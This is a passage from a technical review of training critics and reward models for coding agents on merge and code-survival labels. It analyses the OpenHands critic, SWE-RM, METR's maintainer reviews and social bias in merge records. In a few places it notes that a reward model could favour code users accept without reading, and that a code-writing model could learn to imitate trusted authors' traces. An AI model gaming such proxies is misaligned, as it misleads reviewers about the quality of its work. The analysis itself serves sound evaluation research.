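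survival = (lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines that those commits added or modified)

Suppose a user asks an agent for the account lock from the earlier example, and the project merges the resulting pull request. The work might consist of three segments.

| Segment | Lines written | Lines in the merged change | Merge label | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
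| Agent adds the account lock | 50 | 40 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent adds an email alert, which the user later removes | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent explains the code without committing anything | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

The merge label gives the unwanted email alert the same credit as the lock. Survival separates them, but it can also mislabel code. Wang and colleagues count a line as surviving if the merged change has the same text in the same file, so if a developer moves a good function to another file, all its lines count as lost. They also don't explain how they scored segments whose pull request was never merged. If they left those segments out, the survival labels only compare parts of accepted pull requests and contain no information about rejection.

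An earlier OpenHands critic assigned credit to actions by how close they were to the end of an attempt. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on test results, giving each action 0.99 times the credit of the next one. An action 100 steps before the end of a successful attempt therefore got a credit of 0.37, whether or not it had helped. Using that critic to choose among five attempts raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. Such training requires tests, which most users' tasks don't have.

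### A few thousand labels and 24 features

Labels were scarce even in records from a deployed product. Of 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations, only 9,750 (6%) had a merge label and 5,349 (4%) a survival label. After setting aside a test set, Wang and colleagues had 8,203 merge labels and 4,266 survival labels for training. They added 4,238 attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of repository tasks with tests.

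To also learn from the unlabelled segments, the researchers defined 24 behavioural features, called Critic Rubrics. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work. The other two describe technical failures in the environment. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 labelled these features using the segment and the user's next message, if there was one, without information about whether the project had merged anything.

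The critic started as Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and learned to predict the features and the outcome together. In outline, the loss for a segment is

loss = m × (loss on the outcome) + (sum of the losses on the features)

where m is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 if it doesn't. Both parts of the loss adjust the same underlying model. If it learns to recognise untested work for the sake of the features, its prediction of success can change as well, even if no merge label ever penalised untested work.

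The trained critic takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3. It reproduces o3's feature labels with an average AUC of 0.78, though nobody checked those labels against human judgement in that test.

### Predicting merges and survival

Wang and colleagues tested the critics on 1,547 held-out segments with merge labels, 1,083 of which also had survival labels. They tested each critic on the outcome it was trained to predict, except the critic trained only on SWE-Gym, which they tested on both outcomes. For survival with features, they tried three ways of turning the survival fraction into a training target.

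| Training labels | Outcome predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | Merge | 0.48 |
| Merge | Merge | 0.64 |
| Merge and features | Merge | 0.58 |
| Benchmark tests only | Survival | 0.45 |
| Survival | Survival | 0.65 |
| Survival as a fraction, and features | Survival | 0.51 |
| Survival of at least half the lines, and features | Survival | 0.54 |
| Survival of every line, and features | Survival | 0.69 |

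Training on benchmark tests alone was useless for predicting which code users and projects kept. Training on merge labels raised the AUC for predicting merges from 0.48 to 0.64. This may be close to the limit for such labels, because if rejections are as noisy as those Peralta and colleagues examined, even a perfect judge of code might reach only about 0.68. But the critic may have reached 0.64 partly by using clues about the project or the user. Wang and colleagues held out whole conversations, but they don't describe keeping repositories or users separate between training and test data, and they report no baseline based on each repository's merge rate.

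OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), the company's announcement of the critic, cites 0.69 against 0.58 as evidence that survival is a stronger training signal than merging. But the first score is for predicting survival on 1,083 segments and the second is for predicting merges on 1,547, so survival may simply be easier to predict. The comparison also uses the merge critic that had learned the features, which scored lower than the one without them. Without the features, the scores for the two labels are nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.65.

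The 0.69 also depends heavily on the method used to turn survival into a label. In the example above, the account lock has a survival of 0.8. The first method trains the critic to predict 0.8, the second counts the segment as a success, and the third counts it as a failure. Only the third method gave a good AUC. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested all three critics against the same yes-or-no version of survival. If that version required every line to survive, the third critic had an advantage because it was trained on the same label used in the test.

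The gap between 0.65 and 0.69 could also be due to chance. Each AUC would have a margin of error of about 0.03 even if the segments were independent, and segments from the same conversation are not independent.

### Choosing among attempts at the same task

For a reward, the critic's ability to rank attempts at the same task matters more. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of attempt made a difference in 148 of the 500 tasks, where some attempts succeeded and others failed. The table shows how often the chosen attempt had solved the task. The AUC in the second column compares attempts across tasks.

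| Training labels | AUC on SWE-bench attempts | Best of 2 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Benchmark tests only | 0.59 | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| Merge and features | 0.64 | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.62 | 65.3% | 63.6% |
| Survival as a fraction, and features | 0.62 | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| Survival of at least half the lines, and features | 0.66 | 66.9% | 72.1% |
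| Survival of every line, and features | 0.62 | 66.7% | 73.8% |

The critic trained on merge labels without the features did no better than a random choice, although its AUC of 0.64 was among the best in the table. A critic can get such an AUC by scoring attempts at easy tasks above attempts at hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same task. The two critics trained on merge labels had the same AUC but differed by 15 points in best-of-8 selection, so an AUC pooled across tasks is a poor guide to a critic's value as a reward.

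With the features, the choice of label made little difference. The gap between 72.1% and 73.8% is two or three tasks out of 148.

All these percentages leave out the 352 tasks on which the choice couldn't matter. Over all 500 tasks, the best critic raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%. Perfect choices would have raised it to about 86%, so the critic achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

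### Recognising the model that did the work

The eight attempts came from two models, so a critic could do well by recognising the stronger model's work. Wang and colleagues report results for each model separately, but only for the critic trained on benchmark tests and those trained on survival. The table shows each critic's gain over a random choice, in percentage points, when it chooses among four attempts from one model or from both models mixed.

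| Training labels | Sonnet 4.5 only | Opus 4.5 only | Both models mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −13.6 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +10.9 |
| Survival as a fraction, and features | +1.8 | +0.4 | −10.3 |
| Survival of at least half the lines, and features | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.0 |
| Survival of every line, and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +14.8 |

Without the features, the survival critic did better than chance on Sonnet's attempts but worse than chance on Opus's. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to one model, and that the features make a critic more robust. The best critic with features improved on chance for both models, but only by 3.9 and 2.6 points.

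The critics make large gains only when they choose between models. The critic in the fourth row was almost useless within either model but gained 14 points on the mixture. The one in the third row also did little within either model but lost 10 points on the mixture. A preference for one model's attempts would explain both results. If one model succeeded in 72% of its attempts on the 148 tasks and the other in 44%, a random choice would succeed 58% of the time, and a critic that always chose the same model would score either 72% or 44%. Five of the seven critics' best-of-8 results are within 2 points of 72% or 44%.

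Another possible explanation is that the two models' attempts differ more than attempts by the same model do, which makes good work easier to tell from bad. A baseline that always chose Opus would help to settle the question, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. Without it, the gains of 2.6 to 3.9 points are a safer estimate of what the best critic adds when it ranks one model's attempts, as it would have to in reinforcement learning. A critic that relies on which model did the work has much the same weakness as a merge predictor that relies on who the author is.

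### Early stopping and fine-tuning

Best-of-8 selection requires eight finished attempts. With early stopping, the agent makes up to eight attempts, one at a time, and stops at the first that the critic scores above 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that with the best critic, the agent needed 1.35 attempts per task on average, 83% fewer than eight, and beat a random choice by 17.7 points. With the merge critic, it needed 4.13 attempts for a gain of 13.7 points without the features, and 1.44 attempts for a gain of 18.4 points with them.

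The gains in success are hard to interpret. If a random choice again succeeds 57.9% of the time, a gain of 17.7 points from 0.35 extra attempts per task would mean that at least half of the retried tasks turned from failure to success, which would be surprising for a critic with an AUC of 0.62. The benchmark-trained critic also gained 12.9 points here, although its best-of-8 choices were 12.3 points worse than random. The baseline may therefore differ from the one in the best-of-8 test.

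Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B, a code-writing model, on three sets of 3,673 segments each and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 of 500 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments with the highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
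| Segments in which every line survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on segments the critic selected solved six more tasks than the base model, which could easily be chance. Selecting segments by their recorded survival instead led to 19 more tasks solved than the base model, so the critic's score was a poor substitute for the outcome it had learned to predict. Part of the survival filter's advantage may come from guaranteeing that each segment produced a commit, since random segments include conversations in which the agent only answered questions. Wang and colleagues did not try a filter based on merging or use any of the critics as a reward in reinforcement learning.

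### What the merge label contributed

Adding merge labels to the benchmark data raised the critic's best-of-8 result from 45.6% to 57.1%, which is only chance level. The result rose to 72.1% when Wang and colleagues added the features, but the features also made the critic worse at predicting merges.

This may be because training on the features gives the critic information about passing tests that the real-world outcomes barely contain. SWE-bench attempts with an incomplete implementation had a success rate 21 points lower, as did those with insufficient testing. In the real-world data, the differences were +1 and −1 points. Some faults were even associated with better real-world outcomes, including repeating a failed action and misplacing files (both +6 points). Perhaps agents repeat themselves and create stray files more often in long tasks that users are determined to finish.

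Wang and colleagues don't report a critic trained on the features and the benchmark tests without merge labels, which would be needed to measure the merge label's own contribution. The features aren't always sufficient, since the critic that learned them alongside survival as a fraction scored only 45.6%. But a critic without merge labels might match the 72.1%, and so might a preference for Opus. The published results show that merge labels help to predict merges, but not that they help to choose the better of several solutions.

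In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the features without the trained critic. For each SWE-bench Verified task, they had a language model judge eight attempts by a single model, using OpenHands' fixed list of features, and chose the best one. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen attempts succeeded 58.4% of the time, against 58.6% for a random choice. With Qwen 3.6 27B, they succeeded 62.0% of the time, against 64.5%. So the list alone isn't enough when a judge applies it from a prompt. The 2026 critic, which was trained on o3's answers, might use the features better, but Yao and colleagues didn't test it. They did test the 2025 critic, which beat a random choice among eight attempts by at most 1.8 points for Nemotron and 0.1 for Qwen.

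### Is surviving code better code?

Code survival assigns credit more precisely than a merge does, but code can also survive because nobody examined it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Developers committed 59.4% of all the code that agents wrote, or 65.4% excluding code that the agents themselves replaced.

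The share was higher in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code (69.9%) than in sessions where people and agents both contributed (62.6%). Baumann and colleagues caution that developers may keep more code in the agent-only sessions because they check it less. Their security scans support this concern. Code from the agent-only sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as code from the shared sessions. A critic trained on survival could therefore learn to favour the kind of code that users accept without reading.

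Another possible label is whether the code lasts after the merge, when bugs have had time to appear. But how long a line lasts depends a good deal on which file it is in. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests by people and agents. Their predictions of whether anyone would later modify a file containing agents' code had an AUC of 0.78 when based on the file's size and recent changes, but only 0.70 when based on the code itself. A critic trained on this label could score well by favoring code in files that people rarely change.

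The results also depend on how researchers measure survival. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, compares code by people with code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, across repositories in 22 ways. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner. Only 3 did when the analysis accounted for the many lines that one commit often modifies in the same repository. A label based on later changes has the same problem, since a single decision can determine whether thousands of lines change.

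### Later critics

OpenHands published the critic's weights as version 1.0, and its coding product now includes the critic as an experimental feature. According to the product's documentation page *Critic*, users can have the agent try again when the predicted chance of success is below 0.6, up to three times by default. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, May 2026) adds a second layer of checks for pull requests, in which one agent reviews the code against written guidelines and another runs the software, but neither is a new critic trained on merge outcomes.

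Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, later trained a critic on test results instead of merge outcomes. Their 30-billion-parameter model reads an agent's attempt, explains what went right or wrong, and predicts whether the attempt passed the tests. After fine-tuning on explanations by a stronger model, it predicted about 66% of held-out attempts correctly, the same as always predicting success. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct prediction, raised this to 78%. Hu and Chong had about 119,000 attempts with test results to train on, over 14 times as many labels as the merge critic had. They have not yet tested whether the model can choose among attempts at the same task or serve as a reward where no tests exist.

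## Testing the predictor on rival patches for the same task

Published scores for merge predictors mostly come from comparing pull requests for different tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well a predictor would rank rival patches for the same task.

A high base rate inflates F1. In Spangher and colleagues' GitHub corpus, where projects had merged about 86% of requests, always answering "merged" gives

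F1 = 2 × 0.86 × 1 / (0.86 + 1) = 0.92

That is as high as some of the published scores for trained predictors. AUC avoids this fault, but a predictor can still raise its AUC by knowing which repository a request belongs to. Suppose a lenient repository merges 95 of its 100 pull requests and a strict one merges 30 of its 100. The predictor scores every request with its repository's merge rate, and AUC compares each of the 125 merged requests with each of the 75 unmerged ones.

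| Merged request from | Unmerged request from | Pairs | Share ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient repository | Strict repository | 6,650 | All |
| Strict repository | Lenient repository | 150 | None |
| Either | The same repository | 2,575 | Half, because the scores tie |

The AUC is (6,650 + 2,575 / 2) / 9,375, or 0.85. Both requests come from the same repository in only 27% of the pairs. With 1,000 repositories of equal size and equal merge rates, that share would be 0.1%, so the pooled AUC would hardly change if the predictor became perfect at ranking requests within each repository. Pairs of requests for the same task are even rarer than pairs from the same repository.

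### When the author and project cancel

Let x be a patch, and let z stand for everything that rival patches share, such as the author, the project and the task. If the log-odds of a merge have the form

log-odds = f(x) + g(z)

then g(z) cancels, and patches A and B differ only by f(A) − f(B). A predictor of this form could be badly wrong about authors and projects and still rank patches perfectly.

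The cancellation fails if the code and the circumstances interact. With an interaction term h(x, z), the difference becomes

f(A) − f(B) + h(A, z) − h(B, z)

Suppose A is a thorough fix that changes 300 lines and B is a ten-line patch that handles only the reported case. Let f(A) be 1.5 and f(B) be 0.5. Maintainers accept large changes from core developers more readily than from newcomers, so h(A, z) is −0.3 for a core developer and −1.6 for a newcomer, while h(B, z) is 0 for both. The predictor then scores A 0.7 higher than B if the author is a core developer, but 0.6 lower if the author is a newcomer.

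A good reward should reflect some interactions. For example, a patch that adds a dependency may suit one project and break the rules of another. An interaction with the author's standing is harder to justify, because the code is the same whoever wrote it. Boosted trees and neural networks learn both kinds of interaction even when nobody specifies them. Scoring every candidate as if the same person had written it doesn't remove the interaction with the author, because the ranking still depends on which person is chosen.

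The cancellation also fails if the model estimates z from the patch. A text model might learn that a certain style of comment is common in projects that merge nearly everything. Rival patches can differ in their comments, so the model would give them different values of g even though they belong to the same project.

### Probabilities shrink the differences

A merge probability is a convenient reward because it lies between 0 and 1, but it compresses differences near the ends of that range. Improving a patch by one log-odds unit can raise its merge probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.97 to 0.989. A predictor trained on projects that merge nearly everything will therefore give good and mediocre patches almost the same reward.

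Group-relative training hides this problem when the score is the only reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches small differences again. The problem returns when developers add the score to a test result. Shum and colleagues did this in training with their reward model, SWE-RM:

reward = 1 + score, if the attempt passes the tests

reward = −0.5 + score, if the attempt is unfinished

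reward = score, otherwise

They sampled 16 attempts per task. If half of them pass and the rest finish but fail, the test results alone have a standard deviation of 0.5. A one-unit change in the predictor's log-odds then changes an attempt's advantage by about 0.46 when the predicted probability is near 0.50, but by only 0.04 when it is near 0.97. If all 16 pass, the test results cancel out and the predictor's scores alone determine the advantages, even if those scores differ only slightly. Using the log-odds as the reward avoids the compression at high probabilities, but removes the limit on the reward's size.

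### Splitting by time and repository

To test whether a merge predictor can serve as a reward, researchers can start with checks on existing records and leave the expensive human reviews until last. They first choose a cut-off date and set some repositories aside. The model trains on requests in the remaining repositories that closed before the cut-off date. The test uses requests that opened after that date. A request that opened before the date and closed after it belongs in neither set, because its outcome was still unknown at the cut-off.

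This gives two test sets. Later requests from the training repositories show how well the predictor works on projects it was trained on, and later requests from the other repositories show how well it works on new projects. A project and its forks should stay on the same side of the split because they share code. If the predictor starts from a language model, the cut-off should also fall after the end of that model's training data. Otherwise, the predictor may do well only because the merged code was in that data.

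The margin of error should come from resampling whole repositories. Thousands of pull requests from five repositories are weak evidence about a sixth, so resampling individual pull requests would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### A baseline that sees no code

The second step is to train a model on the same split without showing it any code. The December 2025 study *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* is a good template for this baseline. It covers 3,180 pull requests that GitHub's coding agent opened in response to an issue. GPT-5-mini rated each issue from 0 to 5 on 32 criteria, such as whether the task was small enough for one change and whether the issue named the relevant files. The predictors also received simpler features, including the length of the issue's title and text and the number of pull requests the project had merged before.

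A random forest predicted merges from this information about the issue with a median AUC of 0.72. It reached 0.69 with only the simpler features, so the 32 criteria added little. Some predictors that read the code scored below 0.72 in their stricter tests, though on different data. But the issue-based predictor would give every patch for the same issue the same score, so its AUC among those patches would be exactly 0.5.

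Part of the 0.72 probably reflects how hard the tasks were. Projects merged requests from well-scoped issues 16 percentage points more often than other requests. A model that reads diffs can also pick up on a task's difficulty, because a diff shows what the task was. It could therefore match the baseline by recognising easy tasks, without judging how well the patch solves them.

Anyone who uses this baseline should retrain it on their own data split rather than compare with the figure of 0.72. The study split its data at random, and the count of earlier merges may have helped its model to recognise projects. Beating the retrained baseline is encouraging, but the gain could still have nothing to do with patch quality, because a diff may reveal more about the task than the issue does.

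### Ranking patches within each task

The third step tests the ability that a reward needs. Merge records seldom contain several patches for one task, so the tester has to generate them, preferably with the code-writing model that the reward will train. Tests or human reviewers then sort the patches into good and bad. For each task that has both kinds,

within-task AUC = (correctly ordered good–bad pairs + half of the ties) / (all good–bad pairs)

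The within-task AUC is averaged over tasks. Suppose an easy task has three good patches and one bad one, and a hard task has one good patch and three bad ones. A predictor gives every patch for the easy task a score of 0.8 and every patch for the hard task a score of 0.4. Pooling the eight patches gives an AUC of 0.75, but the within-task AUC is 0.5.

Best-of-n selection is another within-task test, and it is worth running at several values of n because a weak model's picks can get worse as n grows. Shum and colleagues found that this could happen with reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that one is an unusual failure that the model wrongly scores highest.

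The tester should also report how many candidates the model could read in full. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a version of SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and choosing among 32 attempts raised the success rate only from 67.0%, the rate for a single attempt, to 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, the model could score every attempt, and the success rate rose to 74.4%.

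If the reward already includes tests, the most useful comparison is among patches that pass them. There, the predictor is meant to detect differences in quality that the tests miss, so the labels have to come from people.

### Checking calibration

The fourth step is to measure calibration, usually by sorting patches into ten bins by predicted probability:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of patches in the bin) × |observed success rate − average prediction|

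If a fifth of the patches have predictions around 0.9 and only 60% of those succeed, that group adds 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06 to the calibration error.

Much of this error can be easy to fix. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their reward model on different mixtures of successful and failed attempts, keeping the total number of attempts the same. The table shows the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

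| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1 : 8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The calibration error more than quadrupled from the first row to the last, while the AUC and the best-of-32 result barely moved. A model trained mostly on failures learns to expect failure, just as balancing a dataset shifts the predicted probabilities. A tester can correct such shifts by fitting two numbers, a and b, on held-out data:

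corrected log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b

If a is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the patches. It also has no effect on group-relative training when the log-odds are the only reward, because subtracting the group's mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. Calibration matters more when the reward is a probability, especially when developers add it to a test result.

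### Two reward models with the same selection score

Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models, one of which made reinforcement learning collapse. The two models differed in their training data as well as in AUC and calibration.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selecting the best attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
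| Training attempts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures in training | 2 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| Who made the training attempts | Qwen and Claude models | Claude only |
| Training tasks | Several collections | One collection |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to B's lower AUC and poorer calibration. Each pair of attempts ranked in the wrong order pushes training the wrong way, and poorly calibrated scores distort the size of the updates. They also argue that a perfectly calibrated score gives the right update on average, but that can't be true in general. A predictor that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its rewards are all equal, so the code-writing model learns nothing.

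Shum and colleagues' AUC also doesn't quite measure what reinforcement learning uses. They calculated it over 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so at most about one pair in 500 compares two attempts at the same task, whereas training compares only attempts at the same task. A better explanation may be how well each model separated good attempts from bad ones within a task. In their plots of the scores for eight randomly chosen tasks, model A usually scored successful attempts high and failed ones low, while model B's scores for the two overlapped. A within-task AUC for all 500 tasks would test this explanation, but they don't report one.

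Another difference is that B had learned only from Claude's attempts, but during reinforcement learning it had to score attempts by a Qwen model. With so many differences, the comparison can't identify the cause. It shows only that good best-of-n results don't guarantee a usable reward. Similarly, the OpenHands critics' best-of-8 results showed that a good AUC doesn't guarantee good selection.

A bad reward model can hurt a code-writing model's performance far more than a good one improves it. Shum and colleagues trained the same code-writing model with each of four rewards and tested it on benchmarks beyond SWE-bench Verified. The badly calibrated reward model in the last row was trained on 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM.

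| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Badly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Adding SWE-RM to the tests gained 1.5 to 2.5 points, while replacing the tests with the badly calibrated model lost 8 to 15 points. SWE-RM's labels came from tests, which are usually cleaner than merge records, so a merge predictor needs at least as much checking before anyone trains with it.

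### Asking maintainers for fresh verdicts

The last step is to have maintainers review new patches, because merge outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent's work, as Peralta and colleagues concluded.

The best example to follow for this step is a study published in March 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited four active maintainers of widely used Python projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, about three per issue, and 47 patches by people that the projects had merged.

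METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories, restored to their state at the time of each issue. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub without being told who or what had written them. Each issue appeared at most once per wave of reviews, so nobody judged rival patches side by side. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason if they requested changes, estimated how close the patch was to mergeable, and rated their confidence. The main analysis covered only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

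The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as the practical maximum and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by it, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests (standard error 2.7). The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

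Maintainers rejected some patches over style and project conventions, but rejected others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Patches that passed the tests therefore still had plenty of problems for a good predictor to detect. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing an issue several times.

The 68% acceptance rate is also a reason for caution about merge labels, because the new reviewers requested changes to about 15 of the 47 merged patches. Some of these disagreements may come from stricter standards today or from missing context, and a request for changes is milder than a rejection. But a predictor that had learned the old decisions perfectly would still disagree with the new reviewers on about a third of these patches. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't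 include this uncertainty.

The study has other limits. The maintainers may have recognised some of the merged patches. They had no automated checks to consult, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. The AI models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to feedback, as human contributors usually can, so METR doesn't claim they were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study can't measure how often two maintainers of one project agree.

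METR's study design could be used to test a merge predictor with few changes, though METR didn't do this. The code-writing model produces several patches per task, and maintainers review them without seeing the predictor's scores. The tester then counts how often the predictor scored an accepted patch above a rejected one for the same task. About 190 such pairs, each from a different task, would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a predictor that is right 60% of the time from guessing. A second maintainer should review some of the same patches, to show how much agreement is possible. The tester can also compare the acceptance rate of the predictor's top choices with that of patches picked at random from those that pass the tests.

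### Writing the criteria in advance

Maintainers can also write down their standards before seeing the patches, as they did for FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser signs of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs check most of the correctness criteria, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

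Each task's author also had to write four solutions of deliberately different quality, to check that the scores separated them. That gives six pairs per task, or 900 in all, which would be an excellent test of whether a reward model can rank solutions to the same task. Other researchers can copy the method, but they can't use these pairs because Lu and colleagues had no plans to publish the tasks, in case models trained on them.

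Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the first version. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The reference solution differs from the patch the project merged in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability. Some of the differences may not be corrections, but the 80% figure is another reason not to treat the merged patch as the ideal answer.

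Even a careful reviewer can accept code that doesn't work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged performance fixes by coding agents. Under the study's main workload, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 had no significant gain or made the code slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. FrontierCode automatically checks for such tests by running the agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail. A trial of a merge predictor could run the same check, and measure any claimed speed-up, before asking maintainers for their verdicts.

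## Finding and reducing social bias in the predictor

METR's maintainers didn't know who had written the patches they reviewed. In ordinary code review, the person deciding can see the author's name, history and role in the project, so merge labels reflect opinions of the author as well as the code. If the predictor adds a fixed bonus for the author, it cancels out when all the patches being compared for a task have the same author. But authors also leave traces in their code and descriptions, and a code-writing model can learn to imitate these traces.

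### How strongly merging follows the author

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to 6,618 pull requests by people and 33,596 by coding agents, using 64 features in six families. Features describing the submitter accounted for 69% of the model's fit for human requests and 76% for agent requests. Reviews and discussion came next, with 7% and 5%.

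Self-merging seems to explain most of this. For human requests, the odds of a merge were about 219 times as high when the submitter was also the integrator as when someone else was. For agent requests, they were about 5,419 times as high. A predictor couldn't use this feature at submission, and self-merges are weak evidence of how reviewers treat well-known authors.

An author's role in the project is a better measure of standing. In the nf-core community, members and owners had 18.89 times the odds of a merge that strangers had, and past contributors had 7.70 times, according to *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems*. These odds ratios are adjusted for the repository, the target branch and other features. If a project merges 60% of strangers' requests, multiplying the odds by 18.89 raises the merge rate to 97%. Including a checklist in the request was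 associated with 3.20 times the odds of a merge, and mentioning tests with 1.80 times.

The nf-core figures are adjusted associations from a model that doesn't support significance tests. The figure for contributors may also be too high because of the retroactive role updates that Dey and Mockus warned about.

Personal ties are also associated with acceptance. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, analysed 659,501 closed requests from 12,482 projects. The odds of acceptance were 2.87 times as high when the submitter followed the person who closed the request on GitHub, compared with 1.17 times when the request included tests. Collaborators, who have direct access to the repository, had 3.90 times the odds of acceptance, but only 1.64 times once the model included the project's age, team size and popularity,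 so part of their apparent advantage came from differences between projects. Tsay and colleagues caution that they recorded some social measures when they collected the data, after the requests had closed. Some submitters may have started following a maintainer after the maintainer accepted their work.

*Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell et al., 2017) studied about three million pull requests from 2010 to 2015, taking developers' genders from their public Google+ profiles. Projects merged 78.7% of women's requests and 74.6% of men's. Among outsiders whose GitHub profiles revealed their gender, however, women had a lower merge rate than men. Outsider women's merge rate was 12.0% lower when their profiles revealed their gender than when they were gender-neutral, while outsider men's was 3.8% lower. Among requests that were similar in other measured respects, identifiable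 men still had a 1.2% higher merge rate than identifiable women, while men and women with neutral profiles had about the same rate.

This pattern is consistent with bias, but Terrell and colleagues say that their data don't prove it. Developers choose what their profiles show, and those who show a name and photograph may differ in other ways. Comparing only overall merge rates can also miss a disadvantage, since the overall rates in this study favoured women.

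Nadri and colleagues found a similar pattern for perceived ethnicity. After controls, submitters perceived as White had 6% to 10% higher odds of acceptance than those perceived as Hispanic or as Asian or Pacific Islander. They observe that a merge predictor could use this relationship as a feature. Doing so might make its forecasts slightly more accurate, but a reward model would learn nothing about code from it.

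### Skill or standing

Part of each association may reflect real differences in skill or knowledge of the project. Members know the code and the project's plans, so they may send better patches and propose fewer unwanted changes. Controlling for a change's size or the presence of tests doesn't account for whether the change is correct. Terrell and colleagues found that men's merge rate was 2.9% higher after 32 requests than after 16. Perhaps experience had improved their code or earned them trust, or less successful contributors had stopped submitting.

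Trust can also affect how carefully reviewers read the code. Tsay and colleagues suggest that managers who know the submitter skip part of the evaluation, for example by assuming that the submitter has already run the tests. They are then less likely to find flaws. If this is right, a merge is weaker evidence of quality for an insider's code than for an outsider's.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written requests. When a newcomer submitted such a request, respondents put more weight on the newcomer's visible participation in the review than on reputation alone. But respondents may understate the role of reputation because they don't notice how much a familiar name affects their decisions.

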